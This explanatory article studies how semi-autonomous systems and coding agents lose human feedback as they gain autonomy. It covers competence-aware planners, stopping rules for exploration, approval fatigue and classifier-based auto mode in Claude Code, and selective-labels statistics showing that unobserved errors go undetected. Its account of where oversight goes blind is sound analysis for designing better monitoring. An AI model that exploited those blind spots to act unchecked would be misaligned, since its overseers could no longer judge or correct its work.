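# How an autonomous system loses human feedback once it stops asking for help

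## How a system learns from people when it may act alone

A semi-autonomous system does part of its work alone and relies on a person for the rest. Examples include cars with a safety driver, delivery robots that wait for help at a heavy door, and software agents that ask before they send a payment. Engineers can rarely decide before deployment where such a system may act alone, because they cannot foresee every situation it will meet. Some systems therefore learn this during deployment from the responses of people, who approve some actions, refuse others and sometimes take over the controls.

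Once a system does well enough to act alone, people stop approving and overriding its actions, so it no longer receives the evidence that justified letting it act alone. If its skill later falls, or the people around it come to expect something different, it receives no signal of the change. How much harm this does depends on what the system learns from people and which of their responses can still reach it once it has more freedom.

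The competence-aware system, which Connor Basich, Shlomo Zilberstein and colleagues introduced in 2020, is one of the more fully developed designs. It uses a planner, a program that compares courses of action and picks the one with the lowest expected cost. Besides choosing what the machine does next, as an ordinary planner does, it chooses how closely a person should be involved while the machine does it. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) gives the model in its plainest form, and *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) gives the full journal version with definitions and proofs.

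### Four levels of autonomy and their signals

Both papers use four levels of autonomy. Each level determines how much the system may do without its supervisor, the person who approves, refuses or overrides its actions. The level also determines which feedback signals the system can receive.

| Level of autonomy | What the supervisor does | Possible signals | Cost to the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
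| No autonomy | Carries out the action, by hand or by remote control | None | 10 |
| Verified autonomy | Says yes or no before the action | Approval, refusal | 2 |
| Supervised autonomy | Watches, ready to take over | Override, or no override | 1 |
| Unsupervised autonomy | Nothing | None, or a rare override | 0 |

The costs come from a driving simulation in the 2022 paper. In the same units, a turn at a junction has a cost of 10 and waiting for a moment has a cost of 1.

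Verified autonomy produces the most signals, because the system asks a question every time and, in the 2020 version, always gets an answer. Under supervised autonomy, the system gets an explicit signal only when the supervisor takes control, for example by braking or steering. But an action that passes without an override is also informative, because a supervisor was there and could have stepped in. The system records "no feedback" and learns that people tend to let this action pass.

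The two versions differ in whether a person can override the system at the top level, where it acts unsupervised. The 2020 version by Basich and colleagues allowed overrides only under supervised autonomy. The 2022 version also allows them at the top level if a person happens to be present and able to take over, but it doesn't require anyone to be there. Basich and colleagues expect overrides to be less likely at this level than under supervision, perhaps with probability zero, which is the value they used in the driving simulation.

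In both versions, though, an unsupervised action normally leaves a record of "no feedback", even if nobody was watching. Under supervision, an action leaves the same record when someone watched it and it had no faults.

Software agents have similar levels of autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver level roughly corresponds to verified autonomy. The paper treats the level as a design decision that a developer can make separately from the agent's capability. In a competence-aware system, the developer sets the initial level, and feedback then changes it.

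### Permissions, forecasts and costs

The *autonomy profile* lists the levels of autonomy the system may use for each action in each situation. Some entries stay fixed because, for example, the law may forbid a car to drive itself in a school zone, or snow may interfere with its sensors. Others are tentative because the developers started cautiously and expect to loosen them. The planner searches only among plans that the profile permits, even if others look better.

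The *feedback profile* forecasts how the supervisor will respond. For a closed door under supervised autonomy, it might give a 4 percent chance of an override and 96 percent of none. In the simulations, the profile starts with every possible signal equally likely, and the system re-estimates it from logged responses. The forecast also depends on the autonomy level the system used a moment earlier, since a supervisor who has already been watching may understand what the machine is doing and be slower to intervene.

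These forecasts enter the planner's picture of what will happen next. Under supervised autonomy, the probability of ending up in a new situation $s'$ is

$$P(s') = \lambda(\text{no override})\,T(s') + \lambda(\text{override})\,\tau(s').$$

The two $\lambda$ terms are the feedback profile's forecasts. $T$ describes where the system's own action leads, and $\tau$ describes where the supervisor would lead the system after taking control. The 2022 version uses the same formula at the top level. When the override probability is zero, the formula reduces to $T$, which is the 2020 version.

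The planner then adds up the costs of the action itself, of running at a given level (waiting for a remote operator to come free, for example) and of the supervisor's effort. The cost of effort covers time the supervisor could have spent on something else, and it can include stress. In the driving simulation, a refusal also adds a cost of 3 and an override adds 10.

Suppose the supervisor would object to a maneuver 4 percent of the time. Leaving aside the cost of the maneuver itself, full human control costs 10. Asking first costs 2 plus 0.04 × 3, or 2.12, and a refusal also makes the planner look for another action. Acting under supervision costs 1 plus 0.04 × 10, or 1.4, and acting alone costs nothing. Minimizing cost therefore favors more autonomy wherever the profile allows it. The zero cost of acting alone accounts for the supervisor's effort and objections, but not for bad results that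 nobody notices, unless the designers have included those in the cost of the action. Much of the protection against unwise independence therefore has to come from the permissions.

### How the system gains a new permission

A car that has only overtaken under supervision has no record of how people respond when it overtakes unsupervised. It has to try a level of autonomy to learn about it, but trying levels freely would mean acting without permission. Basich and colleagues prevent this with *gated exploration*. From time to time, the system randomly draws a candidate level from those it already has and those directly next to them, favoring levels with lower estimated penalties. If the profile already permits the candidate, nothing changes. Otherwise, the system asks the supervisor and adds the level to the profile for that situation and action only if the supervisor approves.

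Their example is a car that may overtake a parked truck only when a person is supervising or more closely involved. The car learns that its driver rarely overrides the maneuver in daylight with clear visibility and sparse traffic. It then asks for permission to overtake unsupervised in those conditions only.

If the opening profile contains no level that the supervisor would reject, gated exploration is guaranteed never to add one. The proof is short because every addition needs the supervisor's approval, but it assumes that what the supervisor would accept doesn't change. The rule also has no step for removing levels. The planner can still return to a lower level by itself when new overrides make the higher one look worse, but it has to receive those overrides first.

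### One cycle at a door

In a 2020 paper, Basich and colleagues simulate a robot that delivers packages on a college campus, where doors can be heavy or light and open with a push or a pull. Suppose this robot reaches a closed door and already has permission to open doors under supervision.

The planner starts from the situation and the level the robot used last, and compares the permitted options. The robot could open the door while someone watches, ask for approval first, have the supervisor open it, or take another route. Supervised opening ranks best, and at that level the supervisor has to be in place before the robot touches the door. When the robot pushes the door, the record for this door shows whether the supervisor overrode it. If the supervisor takes over, the robot also learns where the intervention led.

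Each record contains the situation, the action, the level of autonomy and the feedback signal. The system re-estimates its feedback profile after adding each record, so the planner uses slightly different forecasts at the next closed door. Gated exploration runs less often, after several of these cycles.

### Competence as a level

In most technical writing, competence is a score, such as the share of tasks a machine completes correctly. Basich and colleagues define it as a level of autonomy. For an action $a$ in a situation $s$,

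$$\chi(s,a) = \arg\min_{l}\; q^*(s,(a,l);\lambda_H).$$

Here $\lambda_H$ stands for the supervisor's true response probabilities, which the system can only estimate. The function $q^*$ gives the total expected cost of taking the action at level $l$ and planning optimally from then on. Competence is the level at which that cost is lowest. It might be "unsupervised" for one door and "no autonomy" for another. The authors prove that a system will eventually settle at its competence everywhere under certain conditions, including that it keeps receiving feedback.

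The definition of competence includes the supervisor's responses, so it describes the human and the machine together. In one example from the 2022 paper, a car waits behind an obstruction while oncoming traffic passes. A queue forms behind it, and the person inside feels social pressure and takes over. The override counts against letting the car wait on its own, even though waiting was the safe choice. The same robot can also have different competence under different supervisors. When Basich and colleagues looked at overrides by two safety drivers on a real prototype, one feature of the driving situation had a correlation of 0.27 with a certain type of override for one driver and −0.20 for the other.

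What a system learns from feedback also depends on what it can perceive. Suppose a robot opens push doors perfectly but cannot open pull doors, and has no way to represent the difference. Its supervisor always approves the push doors and refuses the pull doors, but the answers look random to the robot. It may settle on a low level of autonomy for all doors, including those it opens without fault.

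Basich and colleagues chose this definition partly to avoid setting an arbitrary percentage as the pass mark for competence. That is a reasonable aim for a planner, which needs to know what to do next, but the level alone does not show how often the machine's actions succeed. It can also mislead, because a supervisor who overlooks sloppy work makes independence look better than it is, and a nervous one makes it look worse. To deal with this, Basich and colleagues assume that the supervisor understands the machine well enough to stop actions it cannot perform, and responds with probabilities that do not change over time. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Basich's 2023 dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, covers missing features, several operators, and feedback about what people expect the machine to do next. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual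 Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) allows the operators' behavior to change during deployment.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, take the success-rate route. Their robot chooses, at the start of each task, between a human operator and its own controllers. For each controller it estimates a probability of success $\hat p$ and the uncertainty $\hat\sigma$ of that estimate. It then picks the option with the lowest value of

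$$(1-\hat p-\alpha\hat\sigma)\,c_f \;+\; c_d \text{ if a human takes the task},$$

where $c_f$ is the human time needed to rescue the robot after a failure, $c_d$ is the time a demonstration takes, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly uncertainty counts in an option's favor. A controller with a thin record thus gets a chance to prove itself.

In this setting the robot either reaches its goal or fails, and the system records the outcome no matter who was in control. The exploration robot in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) can also measure its own results. It learns when to alert its operator, and in training it also learns to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much it would make after an intervention. Progress is measured as newly explored area, which the robot can map without anyone's opinion. Both robots can therefore still record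 their outcomes when they act alone, which is harder for a machine whose results only a person can judge.

### The door robot in numbers

For example, a delivery robot might open 100 doors a day. It can sense whether a door has opened, but only a person can tell whether the door was damaged. An opening is good if a supervisor who watches it is satisfied, and bad otherwise. The robot's *competence estimate* is its current estimate of the fraction of unaided openings that would satisfy the supervisor. This is a number between 0 and 1, unlike competence in Basich's sense.

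The true rate of good openings, $p$, is unknown. The robot represents its uncertainty about $p$ with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that is higher where a value is more plausible. Two numbers, $a$ and $b$, set the curve's shape. Its height at $p$ is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$, and its mean is $a/(a+b)$. The robot starts from Beta(1,1), which is flat, so every rate is equally plausible and the mean is 0.5.

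Each good opening adds 1 to $a$, and each bad one adds 1 to $b$. This follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the height of the curve at each value of $p$ by the probability of the observed outcome given that value. That probability is $p$ for a good opening and $1-p$ for a bad one, so each good opening contributes one more factor of $p$ and each bad one contributes one more factor of $1-p$. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Conjugate priors* (2022) works through the same calculation for a bent coin, where 8 heads and 4 tails from a flat start lead to Beta(9,5).

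The door robot has made 48 supervised openings, 47 good and 1 bad, in about half a day's work. Starting from a flat prior, that gives Beta(48,2), with a mean of 48/50, or 0.96. The raw proportion, 47/48, is a little higher at 0.979. The prior pulls the estimate toward 0.5, as if the robot had already seen one good and one bad opening before it began.

The robot may act alone while the mean is at least 0.90. This threshold is a simpler substitute for the cost comparison used by Basich and colleagues, who wanted to keep such thresholds out of their definition. Their simulations used a similar one, however. No real person answered the requests for permission, so a program granted the top level when the likelihood of an override was below 0.15 in one driving task and below 0.05 in a riskier one. A mean of 0.90 corresponds to a 0.10 chance of a bad opening, which lies between those two limits.

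A rule based on the mean ignores how much evidence is behind it. Eight good openings in a row would already produce Beta(9,1) and a mean of exactly 0.90, but that distribution still gives a 39 percent probability that the true rate is below 0.90. For Beta(48,2), the probability is about 4 percent. Suppose the supervisor therefore waits for the 48 openings before giving permission. The robot then opens doors alone, and if its estimate of 0.96 is right, about four of each day's 100 openings will be bad. Four bad openings in a row would lower the mean to 48/54, or 0.889, and end the permission, but only if a person sees them and the robot receives the signals.

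## How requests for help die out

In a competence-aware system, human feedback normally stops because the system has learned successfully. The planner penalizes human effort, so once the system learns to handle a situation alone, people no longer approve or override its actions there. The main theorem about these systems covers the point at which exploration ends.

### The convergence theorem

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) sketches a proof that the system eventually finds its competence in every situation. The 2022 journal paper by Basich and colleagues revises the proof and adds an explicit rule for when to stop exploring.

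The theorem covers every *state-action pair*, meaning one action in one situation, such as pushing a particular door. Write $\kappa_0(s,a)$ for the levels of autonomy that the opening profile permits for a pair, $\kappa_H(s,a)$ for the levels that the supervisor would ever permit, and $\lambda_t$ for the feedback profile after $t$ signals. Under the theorem's conditions, as $t\to\infty$ the planner's best plan $\pi^*$ satisfies

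$$\pi^*(s)=(a,\chi(s,a))\quad\text{for every } s.$$

The system takes each action its plan picks at the level that is best given the supervisor's true responses. Basich and colleagues call such a system *level-optimal*.

One condition is that every pair keeps producing signals. In the papers, a pair is "starved" when the system no longer visits it and so learns nothing more about it. The supervisor must also be consistent, giving the same answer to the same question apart from a small error rate, and stationary, meaning the probabilities behind the answers stay fixed. Finally, the system must be able to reach the best level through levels in $\kappa_H(s,a)$. Gated exploration tries only neighboring levels, so a supervisor who would accept unsupervised driving but never supervised driving would keep the system from reaching unsupervised driving.

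The 2020 proof uses the law of large numbers: if the signals come from fixed probabilities, their observed frequencies approach those probabilities, so $\lambda_t$ approaches $\lambda_H$. With an accurate forecast, the planner can work out the lowest-cost level for each pair. Exploration always has some chance of proposing the next level up or down, so the system eventually gets permission for the best one. At that point, "exploration will terminate".

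The proof needs a steady supply of signals for every pair, but the resulting plan may produce none. These are compatible if the human's responses are stationary, because a correct estimate of something that never changes stays correct without new evidence. Basich and colleagues accept that supervisors will probably change their responses as they get to know a system, but expect the responses to settle "as long as the system's underlying capabilities stay fixed". A software update or a worn gripper would change those capabilities. The theorem also covers only the system's eventual behavior, whereas guarantees for learners that ask a mentor address the harm done before that point.

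### When one more signal has no value

The stopping rule in the 2022 paper uses the *expected value of sample information*, or EVSI. This is the improvement that the system can expect in its choice of level if it receives one more signal before choosing:

$$\text{EVSI}=\sum_{\sigma}\max_{l}\int U(l,\lambda)\,\lambda(\sigma\mid s,a,l)\,p(\lambda)\,d\lambda\;-\;\max_{l}\int U(l,\lambda)\,p(\lambda)\,d\lambda.$$

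$U(l,\lambda)$ is the value of acting at level $l$ if the supervisor's response probabilities are $\lambda$, with losses counted as negative so that higher is better. $p(\lambda)$ is the system's current belief about those probabilities. The first term is the average value of choosing a level after seeing a signal $\sigma$, and the second is the value of the level that looks best now. If no possible signal would change the choice, the two terms are equal and another signal has no value.

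The door robot shows how early this can happen. For simplicity, suppose that acting alone is worth $p$, the true rate of good openings, and asking for help is always worth 0.90. After eight good openings, another good one would raise the mean estimate of $p$ from 0.90 to 0.909. A bad one would lower it to 0.818, and the robot would then do better to ask. The expected value of choosing after the signal is 0.9 × 0.909 + 0.1 × 0.90, or about 0.908, so the signal is worth about 0.008.

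With Beta(48,2), a good opening would raise the mean to 0.961 and a bad one would lower it to 0.941. The robot would act alone in both cases, so the EVSI is exactly zero, even though there is a 4 percent probability that its true rate is below 0.90. A block of four signals could change its choice only if all four were bad, which has a probability of about 1 in 59,000 under Beta(48,2).

In general the EVSI reaches zero only in the limit, so Basich and colleagues let the designer choose a small threshold $z$. The EVSI falls below $z$ for every pair in finite time. The system then stops exploring and always uses the permitted level with the lowest estimated cost.

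The proof assumes that the estimate has already converged at that moment. This seems premature, because a lucky run of signals can make the wrong level look best at any finite point. If the wrong level is supervised autonomy, later overrides may still correct the mistake, but under unsupervised autonomy nobody is present to override the system. The formula also treats $\lambda$ as a single fixed unknown, so it assigns no value to a signal that reveals a change in how the supervisor responds.

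### The delivery robot stops asking

Basich and colleagues tested the model on a simulated campus delivery robot that made the same trip in every episode. The robot could see a door's color but did not know what it meant, which differed from building to building. It also had no way to represent poor visibility at a crosswalk, and had to learn these distinctions from feedback. At doors and crosswalks it began with two permitted levels, full human control and asking first, while on open ground it could act unsupervised from the start.

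The table gives the percentage of actions at each level, averaged over 10 trials.

| Level of autonomy | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full human control | 12.5 | 25.0 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| Asks first | 45.8 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Supervised | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unsupervised | 41.7 | 12.5 | 81.8 | 87.5 |

The share of actions the robot took unsupervised fell to 12.5 percent by episode 25, when it took half its actions under supervision, and later climbed to 87.5 percent. Requests for approval fell from 45.8 percent of actions to none.

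By episode 150, only full human control and unsupervised autonomy remained, so the robot no longer received approvals, refusals or overrides. It could still observe where a person took it under manual control, but it could no longer learn whether that person would have accepted its own attempt. The robot abandoned the two middle levels, approval and supervision, because their drawbacks outweighed their benefits on this trip. Basich and colleagues do not expect every system to abandon both.

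After about 275 signals, most of them in the early episodes, the robot was almost fully level-optimal in the situations it could still reach. Across all the situations in its model, level-optimality stayed near 90 percent. Once the robot had settled on a good route, it stopped visiting most other places, so it never found the best level for the remaining situations.

In a second experiment, the robot received a random start and destination in every episode. It reached about 95 percent level-optimality over the whole campus by episode 150 and nearly 100 percent by episode 450, with about 375 signals in total. Varying the routes thus largely solved the problem of unvisited places, but it did not keep people involved. The signals averaged less than one per episode, and most again came early.

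In one simulation, a car had to pass an obstacle in its lane. The best plan turned out to use only unsupervised actions, and Basich and colleagues note that the car then received no more information from the human. It had needed fewer than 60 signals from the human, most of them within the first 20 episodes.

In the 2022 paper, a car that always drove under supervision kept collecting overrides at a steady rate over 100 routes, while the competence-aware car needed far fewer. Basich and colleagues present the difference as effort saved. In the 2020 experiments, all feedback came from help that the robot needed anyway, so learning added no work for the supervisor, but the feedback also ends when the help does.

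### How a threshold sets the amount of human contact

How far requests for help fall depends on the limit designers set for acting alone. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) measured this on purchasing records from a multinational company. The records cover 251,734 cases, each a sequence of steps such as creating an order, recording the delivery and clearing the invoice. A simulated agent learned from the earliest 80 percent of cases which step usually comes next in each situation. It then worked through the remaining 50,347 cases, choosing the most common next step unless a rule sent the decision to a person.

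The rule sends a decision in situation $s$ to a person if

$$N(s)<50\quad\text{or}\quad H(s)>h_0\quad\text{or}\quad w(s)>0.6.$$

$N(s)$ is the number of earlier examples of the situation, and $w(s)$ measures the money at stake on a scale from 0 to 1. $H(s)$, the entropy of the next step, measures how unpredictable that step is. It is 0 bits if the same step always follows, 1 bit if two steps are equally likely, and 2 bits if four are. Raising the limit $h_0$ therefore lets the agent act alone in less predictable situations.

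| Entropy limit (bits) | Human touches per case | Cases completed safely | Completed with no human and no mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.02 | 55.6% | 3.3% |
| 2.0 | 2.26 | 49.6% | 16.1% |
| 2.25 | 1.90 | 45.2% | 23.1% |

A case counts as safely completed if every step that the agent chose alone matched the step in the company's records. The study counts every step that went to a person as correct. Pal and Bhattacharya express the trade-off as an expected cost per case:

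$$C=c_A\,E[\text{decisions}]+(c_H-c_A)\,E[\text{escalations}]+k\,E[\text{errors made alone}],$$

where $c_A$ is the cost of a decision by the agent, $c_H$ the cost of one by a person, and $k$ the penalty for an error. A looser limit reduces the second term and increases the third.

Raising the limit from 1.5 to 2.0 bits saves 0.76 touches per case and lowers safe completion by 6 percentage points, or one more failed case for every 13 touches saved. Raising it further to 2.25 bits adds one failed case for every 8 touches saved. At least over this range, the number of added failures per touch saved rises as human involvement falls.

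Human contact can also disappear abruptly. Raising the limit from 1.5 to 2.0 bits lets the agent handle 33 more situations, mostly routine junctions such as recording an invoice. These situations account for 13.4 percent of the decisions in the test cases but occur in 69.1 percent of those cases, so many cases then run from start to finish without a person. In the full set of records, the share of cases that never trigger the rule rises from 7.1 to 49.6 percent.

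The low completion rates are weak evidence about current AI agents, because this agent only looks up the most common next step. A mismatch may also be a reasonable alternative rather than a mistake, and Pal and Bhattacharya caution that their test cannot replace an evaluation of a deployed system. The direction of the trade-off is more likely than the percentages to apply to current agents.

The study calculates the rule from a fixed log. If a company kept adding the agent's own steps to that log, $N(s)$ would rise, and $H(s)$ would usually fall because the agent always repeats the most common choice. The rule would then send fewer decisions to people, even though nobody had judged the agent's work.

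### Approvals and interruptions in coding agents

Coding agents, which write and run software at a user's request, provide evidence from real use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Its users, rather than a planner, decide how much it may do without asking, so it is not a competence-aware system, but their choices affect the feedback it receives in a similar way.

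Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions had full automatic approval on in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Some of this rise may reflect users changing a default they never wanted. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, as judged by Claude.

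However, more experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work before Claude stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to letting Claude work and stepping in when it needs redirecting. The higher rate suggests that experienced users don't simply stop paying attention, though they may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

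Even so, users can give far fewer signals per action. If a turn contains 20 commands, a user who approves each one gives 20 answers. A user who turns on automatic approval and interrupts 9 percent of turns gives about one signal every 11 turns, or one every 220 commands. Many interruptions are also weak evidence of the quality of the work. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of interruptions, while 17 percent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

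Claude also continued to ask questions. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. But only 11 percent of its stops were to get approval or confirmation, compared with 35 percent to offer a choice between approaches. Answers to clarifying questions help the agent work out what the user wants, but seldom show whether an earlier action was good.

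In August 2026, automated checks took over most approvals in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, new sessions on its individual and Team plans would start in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. In this mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, examines actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

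Anthropic justified the change partly with tests in which the classifier caught more dangerous commands than people did. Users were already approving 97 percent of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. With only 3 percent refusals, a yes-or-no answer carries about 0.19 bits of information on average. When Claude presented whole plans instead, users rejected 39 percent of them, which gives about 0.96 bits per answer. Replacing the prompts therefore loses less feedback than the number of approvals suggests.

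The classifier doesn't replace all of the human feedback. It can stop Claude from deleting a database, but it doesn't show whether the user would have been satisfied with the code.

Across all Claude Code use, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, described running three or four sessions at once and checking in when necessary. One agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three sets of code changes ready in the morning. Customers in a vendor's publication are unlikely to be typical.

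In late October, Anthropic began extending auto mode to new sessions in most of its Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode by default in the terminal and VS Code, and this is no longer limited to particular plans. A person must still approve some actions, including any that a user or organization has marked for approval. Other developers have sometimes been more cautious. Hall, writing for the technology site 9to5Mac, noted that OpenAI had at one point opted out of auto mode for its most powerful version of GPT-5.6.

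### What an empty feedback log can mean

Feedback can stop because the system no longer asks for help, the person no longer watches, or nothing is going wrong. These causes require different responses, but counting how often people override the system does not show which one is responsible.

At episode 150, the delivery robot no longer asks for help. This is the easiest cause of lost feedback to identify, because a competence-aware system records its level of autonomy with every action. A more attentive supervisor would make no difference, because the robot's plan no longer includes approval or supervision.

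A system's approval record can look good even after the person has stopped checking its actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93 percent of prompts and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A competence-aware system would count each of those approvals, and each supervised action without an override, as evidence of its competence, so it would become more confident as the evidence became less reliable.

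Sometimes a system doesn't ask for help because nothing is going wrong. To confirm this, someone has to check the results, or the task has to have a built-in measure of success. Vorwerck reports that the overnight agents at Nuro had such a measure because they worked to improve scores on a fixed evaluation. There is no such measure for door damage that only a person can judge.

For example, suppose 4 percent of the door robot's openings are bad. If a supervisor watches every opening and overrides every bad one, the probability of 100 openings with no overrides is 0.96 to the power of 100, or about 1.7 percent. If the supervisor watches only a random quarter of the openings, the probability is about 37 percent. If nobody watches, it is 100 percent, the same as for a robot that makes no mistakes.

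One cause can also lead to another. A long run of good work gives the supervisor less reason to watch, and the resulting lack of overrides makes the planner rate unsupervised operation more favorably. If the supervisor then permits it, the robot stops involving people at all. The log records the change in autonomy level but not when the supervisor stopped watching.

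## What the system can no longer know: the selective labels problem

When the door robot opens doors alone, its log lists every opening but not which ones damaged a door. Statisticians call the outcome of a case its label, and data like this has *selective labels*, meaning that an earlier decision determines which outcomes people see. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant.

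Write $Y^*$ for the true outcome, with 1 for good and 0 for bad, and let $Z$ be 1 if someone observes it and 0 otherwise. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, define the recorded outcome as

$$Y = Z\,Y^*.$$

The record matches the truth when $Z=1$, but when $Z=0$ it is a placeholder 0 whatever the truth was. The log has to store $Z$ as well, because otherwise an opening that nobody saw looks the same as one that a supervisor rejected.

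For a semi-autonomous system, $Z=1$ means that a person was involved, but that person can supply the full label $Y^*$ only if they see the robot's own action and its result. If the supervisor opens the door by hand, the robot learns nothing about its own skill. If the supervisor approves the opening beforehand, the approval applies only to the plan, and the robot may still scratch the door.

### Outcomes the system can still observe

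The size of the problem depends on how much of the outcome the system can measure by itself. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the outcome people care about from the proxy a data set contains. For example, a hospital may care about medical need, while its records contain the cost of care. Most semi-autonomous systems still have some proxies after people withdraw.

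| System | Still observes alone | Needs a person to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Door robot | Whether the door opened, how long it took | Scratches, a startled passer-by |
| Coding agent | Whether the program runs and passes its tests | Whether the user wanted this change |
| Purchasing agent | Whether the invoice cleared | Whether the order was sensible |

Some missing outcomes turn up later. A caretaker may find a scratched frame after a month, and the robot can learn from it if someone traces the scratch to a particular opening.

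Suppose the door robot makes errors in four of every 100 attempts to open a door. In one, the door stays shut, which the robot can sense. In the other three, it scratches the frame, which it can't sense. The selective labels problem then affects three quarters of its errors. The robot that Rigter and colleagues built avoids the problem because it records whether it reached its goal no matter who was in control.

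A model trained on a proxy can also miss other parts of the outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) studied risk models for a child-abuse hotline. The models predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home, because that event appears in the records. But a child can be at risk in a family that needs a different kind of help, and a model trained only on removals may rate that child as safe. Similarly, a door robot that learns only from its door sensor could learn to push harder because that opens more doors, even though it also scratches more frames.

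### Why the labeled cases mislead

A success rate calculated only from the openings that people saw can differ from the rate for all openings, and more data does not fix this. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) points out that as the number of cases grows, the error rate among labeled cases approaches the true error rate for labeled cases, which can differ from the rate for all cases by any amount.

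For example, out of every 100 doors, the robot might meet 80 light ones, which it opens 98 percent of the time, and 20 heavy ones, which it opens 70 percent of the time. Its overall success rate is 92.4 percent. If people attend only the heavy doors, because that is where the robot asks for help, the success rate in the labeled data is 70 percent. If they attend only the light doors, it is 98 percent. Since systems usually involve people in hard cases, the labeled success rate will often be lower than the overall rate. But people still can't tell from the labeled data if the robot starts to fail at the light doors.

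The standard correction is to reweight the labeled cases. Suppose people see 10 percent of the openings at light doors and 80 percent at heavy ones. Each observed opening gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of being observed, which is 10 for a light door and 1.25 for a heavy one. The eight observed light openings then represent all 80, the 16 observed heavy ones represent all 20, and the weighted success rate is 0.924, the correct value.

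This works under two conditions. Among cases with the same recorded features, the outcome must be unrelated to whether anyone saw it, and every case must have some chance of being seen. A semi-autonomous system can break either condition, depending on who decides when a person is involved.

The planner decides using only features that the system records, so the log contains everything that determined its choice. But the planner always picks the permitted level that scores best. Once acting alone scores best at light doors, the chance that a person sees such an opening is zero, and the weight would be 1/0. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes the same failure in bail data. In New Hampshire, people arrested for murder, among others, may be ineligible for release before trial. If judges never release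 such defendants, weighting other defendants cannot recover the missing outcomes, and a model can only extrapolate.

When a person decides which doors to watch, every door may have some chance of being chosen, but people respond to things the robot doesn't record. A supervisor may notice a wet floor or hear a hinge grinding and walk over to watch. If the robot succeeds at only 90 percent of the light doors that attract attention this way, the weighted estimate is 0.86 instead of 0.924. Nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake, because the data don't include the wet floors.

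### What can be known without assumptions

Even with no knowledge of how cases came to be labeled, the labeled cases put some limits on the true success rate. Suppose people see a share $r$ of all cases and judge a fraction $s$ of those to be good. Write $u$ for the unknown success rate in the remaining cases. The true rate is

$$p = rs + (1-r)\,u.$$

Since $u$ must lie between 0 and 1,

$$rs \;\le\; p \;\le\; rs + 1 - r.$$

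If people see 5 percent of the door robot's openings and find 96 percent of those good, the true rate of good openings lies between 0.048 and 0.998. The range has a width of $1-r$, or 0.95, and would be the same after a million openings with the same $r$ and $s$. With fewer openings, chance variation in $s$ makes the range wider.

These limits show that a small share of labels proves little when the reason for labeling is unknown. With $s$ at 0.96, people would have to see about 94 percent of all openings to be certain that the rate is at least the robot's threshold of 0.90. Seeing five percent would not be enough to prove that the rate is below the threshold either, because the upper limit would be 0.95 even if every opening they saw were bad.

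The robot's own sensors can lower the upper limit. If they detect that the door stayed shut in 2 percent of the attempts that nobody sees, those are known failures, and the upper limit falls from 0.998 to 0.979. The lower limit stays at 0.048, because an open door may still have a scratched frame. To raise the lower limit, the robot would need a check that can establish success, which is usually harder to build than one that detects a particular failure.

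A designer can narrow the range by assuming, for example, that unseen openings succeed at a rate within 0.10 of the seen ones. Then $u$ is at least 0.86 and the true rate is between 0.865 and 0.998, a range that still includes the threshold of 0.90. The permission is justified only if $u$ is at least 0.897, so its justification depends almost entirely on openings that no person saw.

### Partial repairs

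Researchers have found several ways to learn more from selectively labeled data. Some use differences between decision-makers and one uses their agreement, but all of them need some labels to start with.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed *contraction*, which starts from the most lenient decision-maker. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80. To compare a predictive model with the stricter judge, the evaluator takes the lenient judge's 90 released defendants and removes the 10 that the model rates as riskiest. The court knows what happened to the remaining 80, so the evaluator can compare their failures with those of the stricter judge's 80. The comparison is fair if both judges receive similar defendants. Contraction cannot test a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge.

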